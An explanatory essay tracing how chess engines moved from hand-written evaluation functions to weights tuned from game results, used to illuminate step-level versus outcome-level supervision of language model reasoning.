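# What the history of chess engine evaluation suggests about supervising steps versus final outcomes

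## What does it mean to supervise steps or outcomes, and where do both appear in a chess engine?

A chess engine is a computer program that picks moves in a game of chess. Computer chess has a longer record than most fields of people building their own judgement into a machine and later removing it. From about 1950, engines evaluated positions using rules that people wrote, such as that a queen is worth a certain number of pawns or that an exposed king is a weakness. Programmers later adjusted those rules based on the results of games, and between 2017 and 2023 neural networks replaced the rules in the strongest engines.

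A language model can write out its working before it answers, and developers can train it on the quality of that working or on the answer alone. Whether the history of chess engines can inform this choice depends on how closely the two kinds of training resemble what happens inside an engine.

### Steps and outcomes

Outcome supervision means training a system on how its final result turned out. Step supervision, which most papers call process supervision, means training it on the quality of its intermediate steps. For example, one driving teacher might wait at the destination and check only whether the car arrived undamaged, while another sits in the passenger seat and comments on every turn, signal and stop. If the learner runs a red light on an empty road and arrives safely, only the teacher in the car will catch the mistake. However, the teacher at the destination can judge the result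 without knowing the route.

In a language model, the steps are lines of written reasoning. Supervising steps and supervising outcomes can lead to different judgments when a wrong line leads to a right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a model that calculates x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but still answers 5 because the question asks for the absolute value of x. A program that checks only the final answer marks this as correct. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reproduces a real output with a similar error. A reader is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model computed her hourly progress as 60 − 90 = −30 pages, dropped the minus sign in the next line, and reached the correct answer of 4 hours.

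Larger models also make such errors. Mang and colleagues gave 32 competition questions to leading models of 2025 and found unsound reasoning behind right answers at rates of 14 percent for GPT-5 and 48 percent for o4-mini. They chose questions that a small model had solved only through unsound reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) formally defines outcome supervision as showing the learner the whole sequence of steps and one result. Step supervision adds a label for each step, 1 if the step is valid and 0 if not, and labelling only every k-th step falls between the two. Without labels, the learner has to work out from results alone which steps deserved the credit. This is hard in chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put a typical game at about 40 moves by each side, so the learner has a single win,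 draw or loss from which to judge some 80 decisions. The distinction applies to chess at least in principle, since Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, note that it covers any sequence of actions, and that they refer to reasoning steps only because their problems contain no other kind of action.

### How an engine chooses a move

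Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the design that most chess engines still follow in outline. With best play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. A program that could tell which would need to look only one move ahead. Binary arithmetic gives the answer for Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, but nobody has a comparable rule for chess. Playing out every line to the end is impractical. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 continuations for a move by each side and 10<sup>120</sup> for a whole game.

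The engine looks some way ahead through possible moves and replies, which is called search. At the end of each line, an evaluation function estimates the position's value as a number without looking any further. A procedure called minimax then carries those numbers back to the present position, assuming that each player will pick what is best for that player.

Take a tree two moves deep, with one move by White and one reply by Black. White can capture a pawn or castle, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function gives the four final positions these scores, in hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers good for White:

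| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Score carried back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | +300 | −50 | −50 |
| Castle | +90 | +40 | +40 |

Black wants the lowest score, so capturing the pawn is worth −50 to White and castling is worth +40. White wants the highest score and castles. White could get +300, the highest score in the tree, only if Black blundered. An engine that averaged the scores of Black's replies would wrongly choose the capture, which averages +125, over castling, which averages +65. The engine reports +40 as its score for the present position, although the evaluation function gave that score to the position reached after one move by each side.

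Search and evaluation also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Shannon warned that his kind of evaluation function makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White is a queen ahead until Black recaptures, and a program that stopped searching there would score the position as winning for White. Shannon proposed continuing the search until the captures were over.

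### Centipawns and Elo

The hundredth of a pawn in the table is called a centipawn, and it is the unit of most engine scores. For decades, a score of 100 meant an advantage about as large as one extra pawn. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, the open-source engine that appears most often in this history, its evaluation now depends much less on material, so the developers tied the scale to winning chances. Since a change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), 100 centipawns has meant a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, because the underlying model is based on games Stockfish plays against itself. A score of zero means equal chances of winning and losing, and almost certainly a draw.

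The developers refit the scale from time to time. In September 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), they used about two million games and found that a position that had shown 78 centipawns should now show about 100. The engine plays exactly as before, and only the displayed numbers changed, so centipawn scores from different versions may not be directly comparable.

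Centipawns describe a position, while Elo describes a player. Under the Elo system the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of D points the usual formula is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

which gives 0.5 for equal players and 0.76 for a lead of 200 points. The conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has the same 0.76. Only the results of games enter a rating, and a player gets nothing extra for a beautiful win.

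Most games between top engines are drawn, so their scores and ratings need careful interpretation. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. This is a convincing victory, but it yields only 58.5 points out of 100, or a lead of about 60 Elo. Measuring strength reliably at this level takes tens of thousands of games, and ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare.

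### Where the score falls and who supplies it

In chess, the result of the game is the outcome, and the score of a position during the game is a step-level signal, since it arrives after every move. "Step supervision" often also implies that people do the judging, but that is a separate matter. Uesato and colleagues touch on it when they remark that a person grading an intermediate step may judge the step itself or defer to how such steps tend to turn out.

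Who supplies a score and whether it falls on steps or outcomes are separate questions, but they are easily confused. Ought, a research organisation that favours supervising process on safety grounds, classes the game-playing program MuZero as outcome-based, although MuZero's network assigns a value to every position it considers. The label is reasonable because those values come from training on results and not from human understanding, but it describes only the source of the scores and leaves out where they fall. Conversely, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) credits step supervision with teaching the model to produce reasoning people endorse, but that benefit comes from having people as the judges and would be lost if the step scores came from another source. The phrase can confuse even specialists. The writer of *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*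 admits at the start that it took a 7,000-word comment thread to find out what a colleague meant by it.

With the questions apart, there are four combinations.

| | Human judgement supplies the score | Results supply the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on each step** | Chess: an evaluation function whose weights a person chose. Language models: people label each line of a solution. | Chess: a network that predicts the game result from the current position. Language models: a line scores by how often solutions continued from it come out right. |
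| **Score only at the end** | Chess: a game that ends by resignation or agreed draw. Language models: people pick the better of two complete answers. | Chess: match results measure a change to an engine. Language models: a program checks the final answer. |

Shannon's evaluation function belongs in the top left. He called two of its weights his own rough estimates. The best-known counterpart in language models comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which people marked each line of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, giving 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a language model's reasoning. They saw no simple way to automate the labelling, so their step-level scores depended on human judges.

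A method called Math-Shepherd scores each step of a solution by the final answers it leads to. *Athena* (2025) explains that a model completes the solution from that step several times, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. A cruder version gives full credit if any completion succeeds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this estimate needs no human labels on each step but still depends on the final target. A chess player could rate a position the same way, by playing it out many times and counting the wins. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, an open-source engine that learns from games against itself, uses a neural network to predict the result directly from the position. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that its early networks predicted the expected game score,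 while those since July 2019 give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

The bottom right is the simplest combination. Stockfish's developers run a testing system called Fishtest, which plays the current engine against a version with a proposed change and measures the difference in Elo. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program compares the last line of the model's solution with that answer.

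Chess has few good examples of the bottom-left combination, where the final outcome is labelled by judgement. Players often resign or agree to a draw long before checkmate, and the official result then records their own judgement of the position. This is a strained example, because a player who resigns is usually right about who would have won. The combination is common for language models, since nothing like checkmate settles whether an essay or a piece of advice is good. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats human preferences between complete answers as an extension of outcome supervision. The standard formula for such preferences, which Lambert gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Elo curve from chess on a different scale. In it, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

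The table leaves out one kind of judge, the formal verifier, which *The Critical Horizon* mentions. A formal verifier is a program that checks each logical inference without relying on human opinion or final outcomes. Chess has a counterpart in endgame tablebases, which store the exact value of every position with only a few pieces left. When Stockfish reaches a position that its tablebase lists as won, it shows a score of about 200 pawns instead of an estimate.

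### Scoring a position is not the same as prescribing how to reason

The mapping has two limits, and both matter for what follows.

An evaluation function scores a position, not the reasoning that led to it. Shannon's definition of a position includes the placement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move (which can make an en passant capture legal) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Repetitions aside, nothing else about the past affects what the position is worth, so it deserves the same score whether a player reached it by brilliance or by accident. A line of algebra is different, because its merit depends on whether it follows from the lines above. Mang and colleagues use "miracle step" to mean a correct expression that appears with no derivation, such as a correct x = 1003 after several lines of confusion. A teacher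 would mark that step down, whereas the equivalent in chess, a strong move played for a bad reason, is still a strong move.

Lambert also notes that the labels in a process reward model record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the solution is on a promising path. A chess score estimates how promising a position is, so it is closer to a value function, which predicts the return still to come from the current state. In practice, process supervision can mix correctness and promise. Uesato and colleagues had annotators flag the first step that either contained a false statement or made the right answer unreachable without undoing that step, and the second criterion could also apply to a chess position. *MONA* (2025) goes further toward judging promise by having an overseer reward each action according to how useful it looks for the rest of the task.

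An engine also combines its scores differently. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06. Plain minimax scores a line only by the position at its end, so within the search that score acts as an outcome. Shannon expected his machine to give up its queen if its search found a larger gain later in the line, however bad the position looked in between.

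The other limit is that an engine uses its evaluation function during play and not only in training. Shannon's proposed machine did no learning, which he named as its chief weakness. It applied weights set by human judgement directly in play, which is not supervision in the strict sense. A reward model more often shapes a language model during training and is not used afterwards, but Lightman and colleagues left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. They generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. Their experiment therefore resembles an engine choosing among lines more than an engine in training.

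The closest thing a chess engine has to a reasoning step is the choice of which moves to examine. Shannon proposed a second function to rate whether each move is worth exploring. It would rank checks, captures and attacks high and defensive moves lower. He had human thinking in mind and cited an experiment in which a chess master, reasoning aloud, considered 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing a move. He also saw the risk that the function might discard a good move that looks bad, such as one that leaves a piece open to capture.

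Most early programs filtered moves this way. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* records that Bernstein's program considered seven moves at each of four levels, and that the Kotok-McCarthy program narrowed from four moves to one as it searched deeper. Programs that examined every move displaced them in the early 1970s, but selection later returned in another form. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 follows an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move at a depth of 50, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. It sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would have found sooner.

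## How did programmers turn chess judgement into a number?

Long before computers, chess players had rules for judging positions, such as that rooks belong on open files and that an exposed king is a weakness until the endgame. Shannon noticed that most of these maxims are statements about the value of a position, so a program could use them once someone attached numbers to them. Each maxim generalised from many games, and he expected that a player could find a counterexample to almost any of them.

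### Shannon's formula

Shannon gave this formula as an illustration:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ, a shorthand for Shannon's longer notation, means the number White has minus the number Black has, so ΔR is −1 if White is a rook down. A positive total favours White. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. Except for the king's, their weights are the values that beginners learn. Losing the king ends the game, so its weight of 200 only has to exceed the combined value of everything else.

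The next bracket subtracts half a pawn for each weak pawn. D counts doubled pawns, where one pawn blocks another of the same colour on the same file (a column of the board). I counts isolated pawns, which have no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file, so only pieces can defend them. S counts backward pawns. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2017) defines a backward pawn as one that has fallen behind a friendly pawn on the next file and cannot safely advance.

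M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has, and each extra move is worth a tenth of a pawn. Shannon called only the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. The dots at the end stand for terms he thought a serious program would need.

### Scoring one position

Suppose White has given up a rook for a knight. In return, Black's pawns are weak and White's pieces have more freedom. Everything else is equal.

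| Feature | White | Black | Calculation | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 2 | 5 × (1 − 2) | −5.0 |
| Bishops and knights | 4 | 3 | 3 × (4 − 3) | +3.0 |
| Pawn weaknesses | 0 | 3 | −0.5 × (0 − 3) | +1.5 |
| Legal moves | 40 | 28 | 0.1 × (40 − 28) | +1.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **+0.7** |

White is 2.0 pawns behind in material and 2.7 ahead on the rest, so the position scores +0.7 pawns, or 70 centipawns. The formula sets how much each feature is worth relative to the others. A weak pawn subtracts as much as five legal moves add, and twenty legal moves make up for giving a rook for a knight.

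The score isn't a probability of winning, and its plus sign depends on two guessed weights. If a legal move were worth 0.04 of a pawn instead of 0.1, the total would be −0.02, slightly in Black's favour. Changing only the penalty for a weak pawn, from 0.5 to 0.25, would make the total −0.05.

The formula leaves out much of the position. It counts pieces regardless of where they stand, so a Black queen next to White's king scores the same as one in a far corner with as many moves. It has no term for an exposed king, although Shannon included that among his maxims. It also does not account for whose turn it is. If Black is to move and can take an undefended bishop, White is about to be three pawns worse off, and −2.3 would be a fairer score.

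### From one line to thousands of terms

Shannon's appendix lists further candidates, including passed pawns (which no enemy pawn can stop from advancing), rooks on open files, pins, and attacks on the squares around the king. He wanted the evaluation function to cover advantages that last longer than the lines the program searches. He left out forks and discovered attacks because searching a few moves ahead would reveal them.

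One entry on the list rewards knights on eight central squares. Programmers extended the idea into piece-square tables, which hold a number for each kind of piece on each of the 64 squares. A table might give a knight +20 centipawns on e5 and −50 in a corner. The tables take little computation because the program only has to look up a number, but that number stays the same wherever the other pieces are.

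King safety takes more work to score because danger comes from several pieces acting together. Kulju's *How much elo is a good king safety function worth?* describes a simple version from his own engine, which uses tables to assign the attack a value and then scales that value by the number of pawns near the defending king.

A feature can be good at one stage of a game and bad at another. A king in the centre is in danger while the queens are on the board and useful once most pieces have gone. Shannon suggested different programs for the opening, middlegame and endgame. Later engines instead gave each feature two weights and blended them according to how much material remained, a method called tapered evaluation. If a central king scores −60 in the middlegame and +30 in the endgame, it scores −15 halfway between them.

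Programmers often chose such weights for reasons a chess teacher would give. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170219-2200* (2017) records a change in which a Stockfish contributor raised the value of queen and rook mobility in the endgame and lowered it in the middlegame. He argued that bringing out the queen and rooks early only helps the opponent, who can attack them while developing other pieces.

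Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took this approach furthest in hardware. Its designers concluded that speed alone might not be enough, because grandmasters in serious matches learn from a computer's mistakes and exploit them. Their slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, describe the aim of including every evaluation term found in chess books and adding terms for every known weakness of computers. The designers also left room to attach extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

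*Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by the machine's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reports that the evaluation function grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000 between the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, and the 1997 rematch. Some of the new features addressed problems seen in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Human judgement therefore entered twice, first through the books and then through a strong player who looked for positions the machine misjudged.

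Stockfish's classical evaluation was a later example in software. Its developers describe it as a set of chess concepts handcrafted by experts, then tested and tuned in games. The Chessprogramming wiki lists material, piece-square tables, pawn structure, mobility, king safety, space and outposts (advanced squares from which enemy pawns cannot drive a piece away) among its parts. The source file *evaluate.cpp* also has terms for threats, passed pawns, how winnable a position is, and imbalance, which covers combinations of pieces worth more or less than their sum, such as a pair of bishops. The developers removed the whole classical evaluation in August 2023.

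### What was the knowledge worth?

A programmer can measure a term's value by playing a version of the program with the term against one without it. Schaeffer and Marsland did this systematically with their program Phoenix in *The Utility of Expert Knowledge* (1985). They divided its chess knowledge into eight routines and started with a version that had only the tactical one. They tried adding each of the other routines in turn, kept the best and repeated the process. Every match had 20 games, and every version searched five half-moves, or plies, ahead.

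They set the bare version's rating at 1110, below the 1400 of an average club player. With all eight routines, Phoenix came out at 1786, close to its actual tournament rating of 1840. Almost half the gain came from the routine for space and mobility, which was the simplest to write and, in their view, needed no real expertise. This agreed with a result they trace to a 1950 paper by the psychiatrist Eliot Slater, *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*. The three routines with the most rules added the least.

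Expert knowledge may have mattered more than these results suggest. The routines overlapped, so whichever was added first got the credit for what they shared, and some knowledge helped only when other knowledge was already in place. When Schaeffer and Marsland started from the full program and removed routines, the most valuable one to keep was pawn weaknesses, not mobility.

One routine, which dealt with the finer points of pawn structure, seemed to make the program weaker. A version with it lost 8.85 to 11.15 to the same version without it. (The scores are fractional because another program scored the unfinished games.) That margin could easily be chance over 20 games, but the full program also often played better without the routine. Schaeffer and Marsland could not tell whether the routine had a bug, represented the knowledge badly or relied on ideas that Phoenix lacked. Longer matches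 were hardly practical, because the two experiments took over six months of computing.

According to *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, Hartmann examined 62,965 positions from grandmaster games in 1989 to see which features separated winners from losers. He found that material contributed about as much as all the other features together. He put the threshold for a decisive advantage at 1.5 pawns, roughly twice White's lead in the worked example.

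Modern tests use far more games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) records a study of Stockfish's search features in which a developer disabled each feature in turn and played 60,000 games, for a statistical error of about 1.8 Elo. Stockfish's contributors also published a spreadsheet estimating the Elo value of individual evaluation terms, though its figures may be out of date, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20201102-1841* (2020) shows that in November 2020 a contributor wrote an Elo estimate beside each part of the king-danger calculation, partly to help others find parts they could remove.

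Some terms turned out to be worth almost nothing. One called ThreatByRank adjusted the bonus for attacking a piece according to that piece's rank on the board. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20191001-0712* (2019) reports that in tests, Stockfish without the term won 10,630 fast games and lost 10,560, and won 3,177 slower games and lost 3,053. The developers deleted the term. The idea behind it may have been sound, but the rest of the engine made it unnecessary.

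Whole groups of terms add more Elo. In the forum thread he started in 2023, Kulju reported gaining 50 to 60 Elo from basic king safety, and two other engine authors reported about 46 and 63. One of them, Erik Madsen, warned that the benefit depends on what else an engine has, because search and evaluation features interact non-linearly. A term's Elo figure therefore applies only to one engine at one time, and adding up the figures for separate terms would not give the value of the whole evaluation.

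### Knowledge against depth

All the versions of Phoenix searched to the same depth, so a slow evaluation routine did not put a version at a disadvantage. In a real game the clock is running, so more time spent on evaluation leaves less for search. According to Stockfish's figures, a 1 percent speed-up is worth roughly 2.1 Elo in games of about ten seconds a side, so an evaluation term that slows the engine by 2 percent has to add about 4 Elo to make up for the lost speed. At one minute a side, it has to add about a third less.

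In the 1980s, searching deeper seemed to help a program more than adding chess knowledge. Schaeffer and Marsland cite a result that one more ply of search added about 250 rating points. At that rate, the seven routines added to Phoenix together helped it less than three more plies would have. Marsland and Björnsson recall that programs with only elementary chess knowledge could play reasonably well if they searched far enough.

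*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) describes a trade-off between search and knowledge. A program with perfect knowledge would not need to search, and one that could search to the end of the game would not need knowledge. Neither is feasible in chess, so programs combine limited search with imperfect knowledge. Earlier chess experiments had suggested that each extra ply of search added the same amount of strength, which would have meant that searching deeper was always better than adding knowledge. Junghanns and Schaeffer ran experiments in chess, Othello and checkers and concluded that this steady gain was misleading and came from peculiarities of chess and of chess programs.

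A companion paper, *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997), reports that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scored about 80 percent, an apparent gain of about 240 Elo. Later measurements clearly show that the gain from an extra ply shrinks as depth increases. In a newer version of Stockfish's *Useful data*, searching to depth 9 instead of 8 gains 186 Elo, 12 instead of 11 gains 89, and 18 instead of 17 gains 52. Stockfish skips most moves as it searches, so its depths don't match those of older programs, but the trend is the same.

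Searching deeper brings diminishing returns, and how quickly they diminish depends partly on the quality of the evaluation function. Guid and Bratko (2007) found this by running three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The amount of extra depth needed to make up for missing chess knowledge therefore varies between engines.

### Which faults does search repair?

A program handles a position in the middle of an exchange best by searching further. Shannon proposed a simple test for whether a position was calm enough to score. A position fails if a piece is under attack from a less valuable piece or from more pieces than defend it, or if the opponent can give check from a square it controls. The program would follow each line for at least two moves, then continue until the position passed, up to a limit of about ten. In the worked example, the test would flag the undefended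 bishop, and searching one more ply would correct the score.

Stockfish's king-danger penalty was meant to grow quickly in the middlegame and slowly in the endgame, so contributors made it quadratic in the first and linear in the second. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190409-1735* (2019) records that this had unintended effects. The problem is that a quadratic starts out below a straight line. For example, if the penalty for a danger of d is d²/4096 in the middlegame and d/16 in the endgame, a danger of 512 gives penalties of 64 and 32 points, as intended, but a danger of 128 gives 4 and 8, so the endgame penalty is larger.

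The contributor's remedy was to raise the threshold below which the engine ignored king danger. This removes many of the reversed penalties, but the score still jumps at the threshold, even between nearly identical positions. Search can help if the danger soon becomes a real attack. It can also make things worse, because an engine that maximises its score will choose lines that end just on the higher-scoring side of the threshold.

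Shannon's formula can also count one weakness more than once. Black's three pawn weaknesses in the worked example could come from two pawns, one in front of the other, with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files. Counting them as one doubled pawn and two isolated pawns gives a penalty of 1.5 pawns, though the two together are worth only 2. Similarly, Shannon treated the maxim that rooks belong on open files as a case of the general value of mobility, but his appendix lists both, and a program that used both would reward the same rook twice.

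Searching deeper does not remove this error, since the pawns are usually still there at the end of the line. Often the error does not affect the choice of move, because every line leaves the pawns as they are and all the scores shift by the same amount. But when the engine has to decide whether to create or dissolve such pawns, it will give up too much to do so.

Blocked positions are the hardest case. Suppose the pawns in the worked example are locked together from one edge of the board to the other, and no piece can get through. White's twelve extra moves then only let its pieces shuffle behind the pawns, but they still add 1.2 to the score. Even an extra rook may be useless. The game is a draw, but if neither side changes anything, the rule that ends it requires 50 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move. The search may therefore have to look up to 100 plies ahead to find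 the draw, and until it does, every position along the way looks as good for White as the last. Stockfish's programmers tried to correct for this with a hand-written term for how winnable a position is, but it could help only with the kinds of blockage they had thought to describe.

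## What changed when results set the weights of human terms?

Shannon guessed that each extra legal move was worth a tenth of a pawn, and a smaller guess would have turned White's lead in the worked example into a deficit. Programmers had good reasons to include mobility in an evaluation function but little basis for deciding its weight. From the 1950s, some still chose the terms themselves but let data set the weights. In the forum thread *Double levers*, Thomas Petzke, who wrote the engine iCE, argues for this approach. He says chess knowledge helps a programmer pick useful terms but helps little in estimating their values, because the terms interact and nobody can predict the effect of a change without trying it.

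### Samuel's checkers program and Deep Thought

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel described a program that adjusted its own weights as it played. He wrote a list of 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the previous position with the score its search now produced. The new score was more reliable because it came from further into the game. If it was higher, the old score had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the terms that had favoured its side and away from the others.

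This calculation used no human moves, and the game's result affected the weights only after the game ended. The program played as two opponents, Alpha, which changed its weights during the game, and Beta, which did not. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. If Alpha kept losing, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

Samuel set one weight by hand, the one for having more pieces than the opponent, and kept it fixed. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces as efficiently as possible. Without the fixed weight, a program trained only to make earlier scores agree with later ones could succeed by counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes.

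The other weights changed a great deal. Over the first 28 games, at least 20 terms held the largest weight. Two of them lost that position and later regained it with the opposite sign, so the program penalised what it had previously rewarded. It still became a better-than-average player. Samuel at first used games from checkers books only to measure how often the program agreed with the masters. In later work he trained on book moves because it was faster.

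Deep Thought, a chess machine built at Carnegie Mellon University and a forerunner of Deep Blue, learned from human moves. Andreas Nowatzyk wrote its tuning program in 1988, and *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, by Ablett, republishes his notes. The team took 868 grandmaster games and used the results only to discard the loser's moves. It also discarded the opening, then treated each remaining move as the best one available. Deep Thought searched three plies beyond every legal alternative, and the tuning program adjusted about 100 weights to make the grandmaster's move score higher than the others.

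Closer agreement with grandmasters did not always mean better play. Fitting produced the best weights after 10 to 15 rounds, but agreement kept rising until round 20 or 30. The scores of good and bad moves also drew closer together, and the machine's play became more erratic, so the team added a correction to keep the scores apart. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the same approach for the checkers program Chinook in 1990 and got nothing as good as their hand-tuned weights.

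Fitting weights to game results does not always make an engine stronger. In the thread that Ablett started, Antonio Torrecillas refitted Deep Thought's evaluation to the results of 945,000 online games, a thousand times as many games as the original fit used. The evaluation kept the same terms, and the engine's measured strength did not change by more than the margin of error.

### Temporal-difference learning

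Samuel's idea of correcting an earlier score with a later one became known as temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton formalised it in an algorithm called TD(λ).

Suppose a program predicts the result of a game from each position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its last three predictions are +0.1, +0.3 and −0.2, and then it loses, which counts as −1. The changes from one value to the next are +0.2, −0.5 and −0.8. To correct the prediction of +0.1, the program adds up these changes, giving less weight to the later ones:

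correction = 0.2 + λ(−0.5) + λ<sup>2</sup>(−0.8)

If λ is 0, the correction is +0.2, towards the next prediction, and nothing after that prediction affects it. If λ is 1, the correction is −1.1, the full difference between +0.1 and the final result. If λ is 0.7, it is about −0.54. The program multiplies the correction by a small learning rate and changes each weight according to how strongly its term affected the prediction. If a lead of twelve legal moves had raised the prediction, a negative correction lowers the mobility weight.

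Setting weights from results can work even when the starting weights are random. In a reply to Whittington in *TD learning by self play (TD-Gammon)*, Jacek Dermont explains that the real result of a game corrects the scores of positions near its end. Over many games, that information spreads back to earlier positions. Temporal-difference learning therefore gives every position its own score without anyone having to judge the position.

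The method's best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing several hundred thousand games against itself. Attempts to repeat this success in chess were disappointing, partly because a chess position is hard to score without looking ahead.

### KnightCap

In the late 1990s, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver combined temporal-difference learning with search in *KnightCap*. An engine's score for the current position comes from evaluating the position at the end of the best line it has found, so their algorithm, TDLeaf(λ), corrects the weights using the features of that final position rather than those of the current position.

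Their engine, KnightCap, had a detailed set of hand-written terms, which made it about ten times slower than Crafty, a leading free engine of the time. They set every weight to zero except the values of the pieces, then entered KnightCap on an internet chess server, where it played people and other programs. After 25 games without learning, its rating was about 1650. They then switched learning on, and within 308 games and three days its rating reached 2150, roughly the level of a human master. Two repeat runs ended at similar ratings.

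Some human judgement went into the learning rule. KnightCap's score may rise because its opponent blundered, and an engine that learned to expect blunders would play badly against stronger opponents. Baxter and his colleagues therefore ignored increases in the score unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move. Samuel had made a similar change after bad play by opponents misled his program.

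Further experiments showed how much the gain depended on the starting point and the opponents.

| Starting weights | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard piece values, all else zero | People and programs online | From 1650 to 2150 in about 300 games |
| Every weight equal to one pawn | People and programs online | From 1250 to about 1550 in over 1,000 games |
| Standard piece values, all else zero | Itself, for 600 games | Scored 11 percent against the version trained online |

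By the Elo formula, a score of 11 percent is a deficit of about 360 points. KnightCap always chose the same move in the same position, so its self-play games were very similar. Online, stronger opponents steered it into positions it misjudged, and it faced better opponents as its rating rose. The problem was probably the lack of variety rather than self-play itself. Baxter and colleagues mention that Beal and Smith, who added some random moves to self-play, obtained sensible piece values within 2,000 games.

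The learned weights were better than a hand-chosen set, but only by perhaps 50 to 100 rating points. KnightCap also seemed to do slightly better when it started learning from the hand-chosen set, although the ratings were noisy. One likely reason is that some important terms rarely apply. For example, a pawn that can't be stopped from promoting deserves a very large bonus, but an engine that starts from zero needs many games to learn this.

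### Texel tuning

KnightCap learned while it played, but in 2014 Peter Österlund popularised a simpler method that uses games an engine has already finished. *Texel's Tuning Method* describes how he took 64,000 fast games between versions of his engine, Texel, and extracted about 8.8 million positions. He labelled each position with the result of its game (1 for a White win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a Black win), then looked for the weights that best predicted those results.

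The quantity to minimise is the average, over all the positions, of

(R − 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−Ks/400</sup>))<sup>2</sup>

R is the result and s is the score in centipawns after a short search that follows captures until the position is quiet. The fraction turns the score into an expected result, using the same curve as the Elo system. The constant K fits the curve to the engine's scale. Österlund's value was 1.13, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with K = 1.

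In the worked example, the position scores +70 centipawns for White, which gives an expected result of 0.60. If White loses, the error is 0.60 squared, or 0.36. Halving the mobility weight cuts the score to +10, the expected result to 0.51 and the error to 0.26. This one loss is therefore evidence for a lower mobility weight, but a win from a similar position would be evidence against it.

| Mobility weight (pawns per move) | Score | Expected result | Error if White lost | Error if White won | Average error, 50 wins and 50 losses | Average error, 60 wins and 40 losses |
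|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +70 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| 0.05 | +10 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.250 | 0.247 |

The lower weight fits better if White wins 50 of 100 such games and loses the rest, while Shannon's original guess fits better if White wins 60.

A single position cannot show which weight is wrong. Halving the penalty for weak pawns instead would bring the score to −5 and the error after a loss down to 0.24, so that penalty looks even more suspect than the mobility weight. Separating the two requires other positions, where one side has more mobility and the other has better pawns. The tuning program can do this by brute force. It raises one weight by a point and keeps the change if the average error falls. If the error doesn't fall, it tries lowering the weight. It goes through all the weights this way until no change helps.

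A tuning run for Texel's roughly 400 weights usually took less than six hours. Österlund guessed that CLOP, which tunes by playing matches, would need at least ten years. His tuning runs added 99.6 Elo in total. The largest single gain, 39.4 Elo, came from putting back positions where the quick score disagreed with a deeper search. He had left them out because he expected them to add only noise.

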